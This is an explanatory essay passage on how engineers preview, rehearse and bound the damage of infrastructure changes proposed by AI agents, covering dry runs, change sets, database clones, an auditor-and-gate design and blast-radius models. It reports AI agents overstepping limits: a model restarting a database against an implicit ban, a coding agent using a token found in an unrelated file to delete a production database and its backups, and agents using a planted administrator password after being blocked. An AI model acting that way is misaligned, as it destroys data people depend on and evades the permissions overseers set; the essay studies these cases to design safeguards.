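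But in a real change, once the object is stored, other programs in the cluster detect it and start or stop software to match it. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, written for the Kubernetes add-on Knative, notes that none of this happens in a dry run and that the server contacts no external systems. An object can therefore pass the dry run even if the program it describes crashes as soon as it starts.

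In CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, engineers describe a group of resources, called a stack, in a template, and a change set previews the effect of a new template. An ordinary change set compares the new template with the previous one and ignores drift (changes made outside CloudFormation), according to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*. On its developer blog, AWS gives the example of a function whose memory somebody raised to 512 MB by hand during an outage. The next template sets it to 256 MB. An ordinary change set doesn't show that deploying this template will reduce the function's memory, but a drift-aware one does.

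The drift-aware option changes the action as well as the preview. When an engineer executes a drift-aware change set, CloudFormation brings every resource in the stack back into line with the template, including resources that the new template did not change. A reviewer who asks for the better preview is therefore approving a larger change. For some resource types, and for secrets such as passwords, the comparison still uses values from the last deployment.

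Ansible configures machines by running a list of tasks, each carried out by a piece of code called a module. In check mode, each task compares the machine with the desired result and reports what it would change. Ansible's *Validating tasks* warns that modules without support for this mode "report nothing and do nothing". TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* points out that the two modules that run arbitrary commands lack this support, so Ansible skips them. Check mode also gives no output for tasks whose conditions depend on the results of earlier tasks. If one task runs a script to find a full disk and the next deletes old files from it, the preview may show neither. Much of what agents do is run arbitrary commands, which check mode would not preview.

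A database offers a more direct preview. A transaction is a group of statements that the database either makes permanent with a commit or undoes together. To preview a deletion, an agent can run it inside a transaction, note the count and undo it:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01';
ROLLBACK;
```

A count of 312 deleted rows is about what the shop's owner might expect, but if the database reports 48,000, the date or the table is probably wrong. The count is exact at that moment because the database actually deleted the rows before restoring them. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, the count excludes rows in other tables that the database deletes automatically along with the customers, so these need a separate count.

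The method also has risks. While the transaction is open, other programs have to wait to change the same rows. If the deletion triggers code that sends an email, the rollback can't recall the message. In MySQL, another common system, a statement that changes a table's structure takes effect immediately and can't be rolled back. An agent that used this method to preview removing the phone number column would permanently delete the numbers in MySQL, while in PostgreSQL the rollback would restore them.

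### Failures that appear only at deployment

Some facts are available only from the cloud provider, which may not check them until it receives the real request. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often generated templates pass earlier checks and then fail at deployment. They asked six language models to write CloudFormation templates for 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services. Each template went through a format check, then a linter (which checks it against CloudFormation's rules without running it), and finally a real deployment in an empty AWS account. Of the templates with correct syntax, 42.7% failed at deployment.

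On the first attempt, the models produced a deployable template for about a quarter of the tasks. When the researchers gave them the error messages from the checks or the deployment and let them try again, their average success rate rose to 75% within 15 attempts, and Claude 3.5 reached 95.5%.

The 42.7% probably overstates what a preview would miss, because a linter checks less than a preview does. The most common error, at almost 15% of the total, was a parameter without a value. AWS rejected such templates as soon as it received the request, and it would probably reject a change set for the same reason. The models are also old. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4. Their errors in complex tasks included references to undeclared resources and circular dependencies, which Terraform's static check caught before any deployment.

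The rest are mostly facts about the provider's systems. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a template that names an outdated machine image, the file from which AWS starts a server. The template is written correctly, but AWS can no longer create the server. A service may also be unavailable in the chosen region.

Providers now run some of these checks during the preview. In November 2025, AWS (2025) announced that CloudFormation would look for three common problems when it creates a change set: invalid properties, names that clash with existing resources, and attempts to delete a storage bucket that still contains files. The last two depend on the state of the customer's account, so a linter could not find them. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* now also lists a check against service usage limits, but still warns that a change set does not guarantee a successful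 update.

A failed deployment can leave a system half changed. Zhang and colleagues note that Terraform has no built-in way to return to the earlier state, so engineers may have to clean up partly created resources by hand. But they at least see an error message. A change that deploys without error and then does harm is worse, and the 42.7% does not include such cases. A preview of Cloudflare's permission change, for example, would not have shown the oversized file or the crash, which happened in other programs.

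### Noise and omissions

A preview can show the most important change where a reviewer may overlook it. Microsoft's tutorial *Bicep What-If* demonstrates what-if, the preview tool for the company's Azure cloud service. In the example, a new configuration file removes a subnet, a section of a network in which machines receive their addresses. The output marks the deletion with a minus sign in a nested list, below three other minus signs for a setting that the file never mentioned, a label with the owner's name and the network's old address range. The summary at the end reads "Resource changes: 1 to modify." It lists no deletions because what-if counts the subnet as part of the network.

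In Microsoft's what-if preview for ARM template deployments, some properties appear as deleted although the deployment will set them back to their default values. Microsoft calls such lines noise. A function that copies a value from another resource also causes noise, because what-if cannot compute the value in advance and so reports a change every time. By December 2020, Microsoft had closed over 90 customer-reported issues with what-if but still expected some noise (adotfrank, 2020, *What-If for ARM Template deployments is now Generally Available*).

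Both Terraform and what-if can produce machine-readable output, so a script could put all deletions at the top of the approval request. To find the subnet, the script would also have to search inside the resources marked as modified.

Changes that are missing from the output are harder to deal with. What-if stops expanding a configuration after 500 nested templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and labels the remaining resources "Ignore". It uses the same label for existing resources that the deployment will leave unchanged, so a reviewer cannot tell from the label whether a resource will be unchanged or what-if did not evaluate it. In rare cases, what-if cannot analyse a module and leaves out all of its resources. Recent versions of the command-line tool display a message when this happens, but versions before 2.75.0 do not.

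CloudFormation has similar gaps. One stack can contain others, and AWS's *Change sets for nested stacks* shows that a change set created from the command line omits the inner stacks unless the user adds an option. This default especially affects agents, which usually work from the command line. An approval request should therefore show both the preview and the exact command that produced it.

### Previews that change something

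Some preview commands have side effects. For example, an agent emptied Wisp's database with `prisma migrate diff`. Reviewers often let previews run without approval because they expect them to be harmless.

In Kubernetes, the checks the server runs on a request can themselves change system state. The design document *KEP-576* gives quotas as an example. When the server checks whether a team may create another object, it also updates the team's remaining quota. If a dry run did the same, it would use up quota for an object that never existed, so the developers had to change the built-in checks to recognise dry runs.

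Companies can add their own checks to Kubernetes, which refuses a dry run if one of these checks might have side effects. Kubernetes relies on each check's declaration that it has none, so a careless declaration can defeat the safeguard, as with the tool labels of the Model Context Protocol. According to the Kubernetes documentation, `?dryRun=All` prevents side effects but `?dryRun` without a value allows them, a difference a reviewer could easily overlook.

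The command `terraform refresh` rewrites the state file, although its name suggests that it only reads. It doesn't change the real resources, but HashiCorp's *Command: refresh* describes its default behaviour as unsafe if the user's credentials are wrong. With credentials for the wrong account, Terraform finds none of the resources and may remove them from its record. The next plan would propose building everything again, as it did for Grigorev. HashiCorp has deprecated the command in favour of one that shows the proposed changes to the state file and prompts the user before saving them.

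*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a user's 2024 report about version 0.68.0 of aider, a coding agent. The user wanted to review a patch, a file of proposed edits, before aider changed anything. However, `--show-diffs` modified the files, and adding `--dry-run` produced no patch. This was a limitation of that version's design. A maintainer discussed a workaround in which aider would edit a temporary copy of the folder.

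Tan and colleagues designed ETAS, a programming language for agents, partly to avoid this problem. ETAS separates requesting an operation from carrying it out. During a dry run, the program intercepts each write so that no file changes, but still records that the agent requested it. The compiler, which checks a program before it runs, can then apply the same rules, such as "no write before an approval", to both the preview and the real run. In a small test, it accepted a correct workflow and its dry-run version, and rejected four faulty variants, including one that hid a write inside a supposedly read-only reviewer. A preview can therefore reliably show which operations the agent attempts, but it does not predict how a write would affect the system.

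Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change. An agent that can preview a deletion can therefore carry it out, and only the approval step or the agent's own restraint prevents it. Azure's what-if also requires deployment permissions by default. Since version 2.76.0, Azure's command-line tool has offered a setting that checks only for read permission on each resource, so that users can validate a configuration without full access.

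## Rehearsing a change on a copy of the system

A dry run stops before the steps that would change anything, so it cannot measure how long a change takes, what it blocks or which programs fail afterwards. A rehearsal carries out the action for real on a copy of the system, and engineers then measure the outcome. In the notation used so far,

rehearsal = F(action, state of the copy)

Unlike a preview, a rehearsal carries out the change using the system's real logic, including the database's locks and the programs that react to the change, but on a different state. The result therefore holds for production only if the copy matches production in every respect that affects the action's outcome.

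If the agent in the earlier Terraform example applied its plan to a copy of the shop's system and then counted the customers, it would find none, which the plan did not show. The rehearsal would also show how long the website would be offline and which programs could not find the database at its new address.

The copy may be a clone of the production data taken at one moment, or a staging system, which is a permanent test installation that resembles production but usually holds less data. Some companies instead run the changed program in an isolated part of production, where no user depends on it.

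Samokhvalov (2022), in *Common DB schema change mistakes*, advises teams to test schema changes on production-scale data. Copying a large database in full can take hours and doubles the storage. A copy-on-write clone avoids most of this by sharing the original's stored data and storing separate versions only of the parts changed in the clone. Samokhvalov's company, PostgresAI, sells a tool that works this way, and he claims the tool can clone a 10 TiB database (about 11,000 gigabytes) in 10 seconds.

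### PGAIBench and a gate made of clones

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tests whether AI models can safely change a live database, and whether rehearsal makes them safer. PGAIBench gives a model tasks on a running two-machine PostgreSQL 18.7 cluster. The primary machine accepts all changes, while the replica keeps an up-to-date copy and can answer read-only queries. Other programs query the cluster throughout the test. The models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

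The benchmark measures what happens to the running cluster, because current models rarely write invalid database commands. Failures in the tests included broken queries, long waits for locks and stalled copying to the replica. PostgresAI counted 13 cases in which a model acting alone harmed a live cluster.

A high-scoring model could still cause such harm. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for first place, but it violated one task's implicit ban on restarting the database in all five attempts. Three attempts broke the live primary. The other two stopped during rehearsal, and only because the results exceeded a limit the model had set itself.

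PostgresAI proposes a design called AAA, which divides the work between an Analyst, an Auditor and an Actor. A change passes through it as follows.

1. The Analyst, an AI model, investigates the problem and drafts a change request. It can rehearse the change on a clone but cannot write to production.
2. The Actor, an ordinary program with no AI model in it, runs every step on a two-machine clone and stops if a query breaks, a lock causes a stall or the replica hangs. This check is the clone gate.
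3. The Auditor, a separate AI model, reads the request together with the measurements from the clone. It approves the change, rejects it or sends it back.
4. The Actor applies the approved steps to production. No other part of the design can write there. The Analyst and the Auditor later receive the results, so that they can improve.

The Auditor is therefore judging measured effects as well as the text of a command, and the gate costs nothing in model use.

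PostgresAI tested the design by replaying the changes that the models had made. Of these 391 changes, 13 (3.3%) were known to be harmful. The clone gate and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 and approved 377 of the 378 others, which left one known harmful change among the 378 approved (0.3%).

These are good results, but they probably overstate how well the design works. The replay tested the design on the same changes that had informed it, and new changes could fail in new ways. The 378 also included changes that PostgresAI could not classify, so some of the approvals may have been mistakes. With only thirteen cases, a 95% confidence interval for the share blocked would run from about 64% to nearly 100% even if the cases were independent, and several of them probably came from one model repeating one error. PostgresAI also has a commercial interest, since it sells rehearsals on full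 copies of customers' data.

### How a quick change can block a busy table

Lock stalls are a good example of what the gate can catch, because the command involved is valid and usually finishes in milliseconds. Suppose an agent wants to make sure that no order in a shop's database has a negative total:

```
ALTER TABLE orders
  ADD CONSTRAINT total_not_negative CHECK (total >= 0) NOT VALID;
```

With `NOT VALID`, Postgres applies the rule to new orders without checking the old ones, which is why the command is so quick.

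Many queries can read a table at the same time. Each takes a weak lock that prevents anyone from deleting or restructuring the table, and holds it until its transaction ends, as Samokhvalov explains. The agent's command needs an exclusive lock, which conflicts with all other locks on the table. Postgres queues requests that have to wait.

1. At 10:00 an employee starts a sales report that will read the orders table for ten minutes. It takes a weak lock.
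2. At 10:02 the agent runs its command. The command cannot get its exclusive lock while the report is running, so it waits.
3. A moment later a customer opens her order history. Her query needs only a weak lock, which would be compatible with the report's. But it conflicts with the exclusive lock already in the queue, so it waits behind the agent's command.
4. Every further query on the table joins the queue, and each one occupies a connection to the database. If the shop has 200 connections and receives 50 such queries a second, none are left after four seconds, and pages that have nothing to do with orders fail as well.
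5. At 10:10 the report ends. The agent's command runs in a few milliseconds and the queue clears, after almost eight minutes of outage.

If the agent had left out `NOT VALID`, Postgres would also have held the exclusive lock while it checked every existing order.

On a clone with no other users, the command would finish at once and look harmless. The failure appears only if a slow query is running on the clone too, which is why a rehearsal needs realistic load as well as realistic data. But even a busy clone may not be running a ten-minute report at the right moment. A more dependable protection is to limit the wait:

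```
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
```

If the change does not get its lock within two seconds, Postgres cancels it and the agent can try again later. In the example, about 100 queries would have queued by then, using half the shop's connections. Like `git reset --keep`, the command then responds safely to a state that the reviewer could not see.

### What the clones did not reveal

Grok 4.7 caused a failure by removing database indexes, and the gate's checks did not catch it. An index is a sorted list that lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. Indexes take up space and slow down writes, so removing unused ones is sensible maintenance. Postgres counts how often it uses each index, but keeps a separate count on each machine. Grok 4.7 removed indexes with a count of zero on the primary. This also removed them from the replica, where an important query depended on them, and the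 replica became badly overloaded.

The clone included a replica, so the rehearsal could in principle have exposed the problem, but the checks covered only the primary. People designing a rehearsal have to choose what to measure, and they will miss any effect they leave out, even on a perfect copy.

The amount of data can also change the outcome. According to PostgresAI, deleting a table takes milliseconds on a test copy with 128 rows, but deleting a 5.1 TiB table in production can hold up the replica. The number of open connections can matter too. A function that creates a temporary table worked well with no other connections open, but caused severe contention with thousands of idle connections open.

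MIT's learning site, MIT Learn, had an outage of this kind in March 2026. A developer had changed a database query to speed up slow pages. MIT (2026) reports that its two most senior engineers reviewed the change carefully and that neither local tests nor the pre-release system showed any problem. In production, which had much more data and a heavier load, the new query filled the database's storage with temporary files, and the site was down for more than three hours. The eventual fix was to store the count the query had been computing, which cut response times from about 13 seconds to less than a fifth of a second.

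Success on a similar live system doesn't guarantee success on the next one either. Preset, which hosts data dashboards, had upgraded databases in other regions without long delays. But on one database, the full backup that AWS makes before a major upgrade took about four and a half hours. That database's daily backups had always finished within 15 minutes, but they saved only changes since the day before.

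Measurements from a clone can also mislead the model that reviews them. In PGAIBench, real evidence from the clone cleared up false alarms for most models. GLM-5.3, however, approved a dangerous `SET NOT NULL` command after seeing it finish quickly on a small table. This command forbids null values in a column, and Postgres normally has to check every row while holding an exclusive lock. If checking a million rows takes half a second, checking two billion at the same speed takes about 17 minutes, and nobody can use the table during that time. Claude Haiku 5.5 instead overreacted to random variation in the measurements and blocked almost everything.

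A rehearsal report should therefore list the clone's table sizes and load next to production's. GLM-5.3 might still have approved the command, but a reviewer who sees 1 million rows on the clone and 2 billion in production has reason to doubt a quick result from the rehearsal.

### RevenueCat's database upgrade

RevenueCat provides software that app developers use to manage subscriptions. In November 2022 it moved its main database to a new cluster with a newer version of Postgres, a 44-step operation. The team spent two months preparing and rehearsed the move many times. They expected less than ten seconds of full downtime and one or two minutes of partial downtime. According to RevenueCat's *Postmortem for Aurora Postgres Migration November 23 2022*, the disruption lasted about three and a half hours. Customers could still buy subscriptions, but the apps often failed to unlock their purchases.

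The main cause was a difference in age between the test cluster and the real one. Postgres chooses how to run a query using statistics about each table, such as how many different values a column contains, and a new cluster had to collect these afresh. The test cluster had finished collecting them before the engineers compared its speed with the old database's, so the comparison looked fine. On the day of the change, the engineers created the new cluster at 2:51 UTC and began moving traffic to it at 9:34. The statistics for one of the largest tables were not ready, so Postgres chose very slow ways of running common queries.

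The slowness set off reactions that would not have occurred on a healthy test cluster. A monitoring tool ran EXPLAIN on every slow query, and because most queries were now slow, this added considerably to the load. The engineers did not identify the missing statistics until about noon. Performance improved drastically once they had Postgres collect statistics for the biggest tables.

A separate fault affected writes. Postgres numbers new rows with counters called sequences. The copying process transferred the rows but not the counters' current values, so the new database tried to give new rows numbers that were already taken, and the inserts failed. In rehearsals, the team had checked that the data matched and that queries were fast, but it never replayed writes because it assumed they were simpler and needed less testing. Inserting a single row into one of the affected tables during a rehearsal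 could have exposed the error.

*Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) links the whole outage to the missing write tests. The postmortem supports this only in part. Replaying writes would have revealed the counter problem, which the engineers fixed quickly with a script they had prepared. But they would have found the missing statistics only by rehearsing the switch on a cluster that was a few hours old, as it was on the real day. RevenueCat now considers replaying a portion of real traffic the better rehearsal.

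### Experiments connected to production

Some companies' systems are too large to copy. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests changes to the services that choose recommended posts and videos. One request may pass through half a dozen services. Some rely on huge, constantly changing data stores and others on scarce AI chips, so a complete second system is impractical.

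Meta copies only the service that a developer wants to change. Its platform records a small sample of real requests, between one in 100,000 and one in 14,800, and usually replays those from the last one to four hours. It sends each request to both the current version of the service and the changed version, so that differences in the results are likely to come from the change. No user sees these results. But when either version needs data or a prediction from another service, it may call the live version of that service, which is also serving real users.

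These calls make the test more realistic but also more dangerous. In one experiment, a shared ranking service had a timing fault that ordinary traffic seldom triggered. Replayed requests triggered it repeatedly, and the service's machines began to crash and restart. In another, a changed ranking service sent data in the wrong format to the shared prediction service, where the affected programs could not serve anyone until they were restarted. In both cases the damage occurred outside the service under test, so engineers first had to work out which experiment was responsible.

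The platform limits such damage in a different way for each type of service. Experiments use a second copy of a downstream service if the copy does not require too many resources and can be kept up to date. For the ranking service measured, the copies needed less than 1% of the service's capacity. Over 90 days, programs on these copies stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times, many of them in crash loops, without directly affecting the machines that served users.

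Services that are too expensive to copy remain shared, and a monitor watches them during each experiment. If errors persist, it cancels the experiment, typically one or two minutes after first detecting them, but a single malformed request can disable a machine faster than that. When used for prediction, the platform therefore sends all of an experiment's requests to one designated group of machines, so that they cannot directly crash machines outside the group.

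After all three measures were in place, Nadgowda and colleagues observed further faults over 81 days, but recorded no harm to production from the types of failure they had targeted. This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The measures also do not cover changes to shared data. In one case, replayed requests for an outdated model made the model look still in use, which delayed its removal.

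Every experiment adds load and some risk, so the platform selects which changes to test. For a code change, it follows the declared dependencies from the edited files to the finished programs, and it does not test a service if none of the edited files go into it. This rule reduced experiments during code review by 25%.

Settings need a different rule because a changed setting can alter a program's behaviour without changing its code. The platform records which configuration files each running service has recently read, and starts an experiment only if the service has read the changed file. Nadgowda and colleagues also used past data to test a finer rule that tracked individual settings instead of whole files. It would have skipped 72.3% of the changes that the file rule selected. In a final test week, the service later read 1.7% of the skipped settings, so a few relevant changes would have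 gone untested at that stage. The 25% is also a share of experiments avoided, and the researchers did not measure how many faults the skipped experiments would have found.

This suggests using a record of what programs read to decide which of an agent's requested changes to rehearse. The record is evidence about system state, and it can link a setting to a service even when nothing in the request does.

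### Cost, privacy and separation from production

A single copy-on-write clone uses few resources, but agents may need many clones. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a company that hosts Postgres databases, agents created 20 times as many database copies as people did and undid changes 50 times as often. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that copies a database, adds an index, runs some queries and then keeps or discards the copy. Some search methods repeat this kind of cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

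*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that no current system supports such work at scale. Neon's copies answered queries at almost normal speed, but creating them took 25 times as long as in Dolt, a database with built-in version control, and switching between them took 1,500 times as long. Dolt created copies almost instantly, but reading from them became 5 to 4,000 times slower as copies and changes accumulated. For a single approval request, a slower start hardly matters, but slow reads matter more because a rehearsal on such a copy could not show how fast the change would run in production.

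A faithful clone also contains customers' names, addresses and messages, which every person or model with access to the rehearsal may be able to read. After its outage, MIT planned to fill its pre-release system with anonymised data until it matched production in volume, but noted that one commercial anonymisation tool was probably too expensive. It also wanted a separate full-scale system for load tests.

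Anonymising the data can remove the details that would make a change fail. Suppose a migration limits phone numbers to 15 characters, and a few customers have typed "ring the neighbour" after theirs. If the anonymisation tool replaces every entry with an invented number of normal length, the migration succeeds on the copy but fails in production. To prevent this, the tool would have to preserve the entries' lengths, empty fields and unusual characters while hiding whose they are.

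The copy must also be unable to affect the real system. A copy of an online shop's system may contain unsent emails to real customers, which the software would send as soon as someone started it. It may also contain working passwords. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with restricted permissions found and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had rejected one of their commands.

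Kaya and colleagues describe a case in which an agent deleted production data while working on a task meant for a staging system. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS ran into a credential problem during a staging task. It found an access token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups.

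The same researchers produced a simpler version of this accident with small open models. They kept staging and production data on one server running Valkey, a database that divides its contents into numbered sections. Every connection starts in section 0, which held the production data. In 23 trials, an agent trying to clear staging ran the command to empty the current section and emptied production instead. In another 15, agents used a command that empties every section on the server, which would have destroyed the production data wherever it was stored. When the researchers blocked both commands, using restricted permissions based on Valkey's documentation, they recorded no further loss of original production data on Valkey.

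## Estimating the blast radius

Engineers cannot rehearse every command an agent proposes, so reviewers also need a quick estimate of an action's blast radius. Engineers use this term for two quantities. The maximum blast radius is the most an action could damage, given the credentials it runs with. The expected blast radius is what the action will probably damage.

Suppose an agent corrects a spelling mistake on an online shop's website while logged in as an administrator. The maximum blast radius is the whole shop, because an administrator can delete anything, but the expected blast radius is close to nothing. Engineers can determine the maximum from the agent's permissions and reduce it before the agent starts. The expected blast radius depends on the action and the system state, so somebody has to predict it.

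### The most an action could damage

The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent working on a staging task deleted a production database, took place on Friday, 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane writes that the agent decided to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage similar to a disk. It used the access token it had found to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data:

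```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation, and the backups disappeared with it.

The request identifies the volume only by a number, so a reviewer could not have told whether the volume belonged to staging or production. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but if this one is accurate, the agent underestimated the blast radius, and the token allowed the deletion anyway.

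Crane and Railway disagree about how far the token could have been restricted. Crane created it to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. Crane's token had the broadest level of access, which covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

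According to both accounts, the token could do far more than its purpose required. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted only in where they work. A token for managing production domains might therefore still have been able to delete production data, which supports part of Crane's complaint.

Crane and Abdelwahab describe the backups differently. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion extended to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway keeps a separate off-site set for disasters. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, so its customers had no record of recent bookings when people arrived to collect cars on Saturday. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that Railway recovered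 the data two days after the deletion. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

The case shows that an engineer estimating the maximum loss has to count every credential the agent can find, not just those it was given. A backup reduces that maximum only if the agent cannot delete it with those credentials.

The maximum has two weaknesses as a guide to approval. First, permissions limit what an agent can change directly, but damage can spread further. For example, Cloudflare's change to database permissions crashed separate software that handled traffic. Second, the maximum is the same for every action under the same credentials, so it cannot help a reviewer decide which of fifty requests deserves attention.

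### Following the dependencies

A dependency graph is the simplest way to estimate which components an action will affect. Each node is a component, and each arrow points from a component to something it depends on. Reachability analysis marks the changed component and everything that depends on it, directly or through other components.

Suppose an agent wants to run the earlier migration that deletes the phone number column from a shop's customer table. The recorded graph has five nodes:

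```
website  -> accounts -> customers
delivery -> customers
reminders
```

1. Mark `customers`, the table that the action changes.
2. Mark `accounts` and `delivery`, because their arrows lead to `customers`.
3. Mark `website`, because its arrow leads to `accounts`.
4. Stop, because no other arrow leads to a marked node. The program `reminders`, which texts customers before a delivery, stays unmarked.

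The estimate is that the change could affect the table and three programs. Suppose the agent removes the column. The delivery program breaks because drivers need the phone numbers. The accounts program reads only names and passwords, so it keeps working, and so does the website. But `reminders` also breaks, because it takes its numbers from a file that another script exports from the table every night, and nobody had recorded this link.

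Researchers often score such predictions with F1, as Babu and Iyer did for tool contracts. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted failures that happen, here 1 of 3. Recall is the share of actual failures that the method predicted, here 1 of 2.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is (2 × 1/3 × 1/2) / (5/6) = 0.4. A prediction that includes none of the broken components scores 0.

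*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) uses reachability to decide which earlier test results a code change has made out of date. The tool computes a fingerprint for each module (a group of source files) from its contents and those of everything it depends on. If the fingerprint changes, the module is within the blast radius and needs retesting. Across five public projects, this meant repeating 7.9% to 81.9% of the tests. Repeating only the tests on the edited modules would have missed 23% to 68% of the out-of-date results.

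The upper figure of 81.9% shows how broad the marked set can be. In FastAPI, a tool for building web services, 171 of the 195 modules depend on one central package. Editing a comment in that package would mark all 171, because the fingerprint covers the full text of each file. When retesting code, this caution only adds computing time. In an approval request, however, "171 modules affected" would give the reviewer little idea of whether the edit is dangerous.

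### Weighting the spread

A graph can also give a graded estimate, in which nearby components count for more than distant ones. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, do this for programs that repair faults automatically. Their systems consist of many small services that call one another. The blast radius *b* of an action is

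```
b = (1/n) · Σ_v σ( Σ_k α_k · (A^k)[v, t] )
```

- *t* is the service that the action targets, and *n* is the number of services. The outer sum covers every service *v*.
- *A* is a table of the connections between services. Each row is scaled to add up to 1, so a service with four connections has a weight of 1/4 on each.
- *A*^*k* is the table multiplied by itself *k* times. Its entry for *v* and *t* measures how strongly *v* is connected to *t* by paths of exactly *k* steps. At *k* = 0, the only connection is from the target to itself.
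- α_*k* is the weight given to paths of length *k*. The weights add up to 1, and the researchers count paths of up to three steps.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total for each service into a number between 0 and 1.

The researchers fit the weights and the curve to records of past actions. For each service, the records show whether its response time, error rate or load deviated from normal within 60 seconds of the action. The output of σ is therefore an estimated probability that the service will be disturbed, and *b* is the expected share of services disturbed.

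In the shop example, let the weights be 0.5 for the target, 0.3 for one step and 0.2 for two steps. The totals are then 0.5 for `customers`, 0.3 each for `accounts` and `delivery`, 0.2 for `website` and 0 for `reminders`. Suppose the fitted curve turns these into probabilities of 0.95, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.02. They average 0.49, so the action would disturb about half of the five components.

Dai and colleagues give the example of two repairs that each have a 70% chance of success. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70, and clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies) has a blast radius of 0.10. Their program rejects a repair if the blast radius or the model's uncertainty is too high, or if the repair is too hard to undo.

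The researchers tested the program on a 41-service practice system for booking train tickets. Repairs failed or made matters worse in 11.2% of cases, compared with 18.3% for a fixed list of repairs. However, the program referred 36.5% of its decisions to people, while the fixed list referred none. When they set several other learned methods to refer about 34%, those methods' failure rates were between 13.8% and 14.8%, compared with 11.4% for the program. These results are for the whole program and do not show how accurate the blast-radius score alone was.

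A more basic limitation is that the formula uses the action only to find the target, so restarting a database and deleting it would receive the same score. The formula also relies on the recorded connections, and in the shop example it gives `reminders` almost no chance of breaking. The researchers add that the weights may need refitting where connections between services change within minutes.

### Learning from what broke

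A model can learn to predict whether a particular change will break a particular program by training on changes that engineers have already tried. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *Software World Models*. They were concerned with coding agents that edit one program, see its tests pass and unknowingly break another program that depends on it.

They define the blast set of an action *a* in state *s* as

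B(*s*, *a*) = all components whose health changes when *a* runs in *s*

A component's health is either "ok" or "broken". The blast set is the part of effect = F(action, state) that concerns whether components still work. It excludes harm that breaks no component, such as a leak of customer data.

A hidden channel is a dependency missing from the recorded graph, like the nightly export in the shop example. Su and colleagues built simulated systems of four to seven services and removed links from the recorded graphs, at rates meant to resemble how often real mapping tools miss them. They removed 60% of the links for database reads and 35% of those for calls between services, but none of the declared dependencies on shared libraries. In the test systems, 34.8% of the broken components were connected to the change only through a missing link.

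The training works as follows.

1. A program restores a practice system to a saved state, applies a change and records what breaks. It then tries other changes from the same state, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the change.
2. To make good use of a limited number of runs, the program can favour components where reachability has been wrong before. On real software libraries, 24.4% of the changes chosen this way revealed a failure through a hidden channel, compared with 15.7% of randomly chosen changes. All of these changes had passed the edited library's own tests.
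3. The researchers train a small language model on the records. The model receives a description of the change, the dependencies up to two steps away and any known health results. It learns to list the components that will break.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes six answers for each example. A program scores each answer mainly by its F1 against the components that really broke, and training makes the better answers more likely.

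On 90 changes to simulated systems that the model had not seen, its average F1 was 0.571 over three training runs, compared with 0.431 for reachability. The advantage came from predicting failures that spread through hidden channels. In a wider comparison that included other versions of the model, F1 for these failures was 0.304, compared with 0.189 for reachability. Reachability was still better at predicting failures along recorded links, so an engineer would benefit from using both.

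A logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, had a higher F1 than the language model in the same test. It used the type of change and a few facts about the graph. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on real outcomes rather than from the language model.

Performance on real libraries was weaker. For failures that the graph missed, F1 was 0.198 for the model and 0.137 for reachability. Training still helped agents that had to find and update the affected programs themselves. They identified 50% of those programs in advance, up from 28%, and left an average of 0.31 services broken per task instead of 0.39. An approver who relied on such an agent's list would still miss half of the affected programs.

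### The error floor

In Remark 1, Su and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that uses only the recorded graph and the proposed change. Suppose 100 systems have identical graphs and receive the same change. The delivery program breaks in 30 of them, while the other 70 run a version of it that can handle the change. Because the graphs don't show which version each system runs, such a method must give the same prediction for all 100.

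The proof measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting "broken" as 1 and "ok" as 0. Since 30% of the systems break, predicting 1 for every system gives an average error of 0.70, and predicting 0 gives 0.30. The best possible prediction is the true share, 0.3, which gives an average error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

No method with the same inputs can have a lower average error. For a component that breaks with probability *p* among systems that look alike, the floor is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of the outcome. The floor for a whole system is the sum over its components:

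average error ≥ average of Var(B | graph, action)

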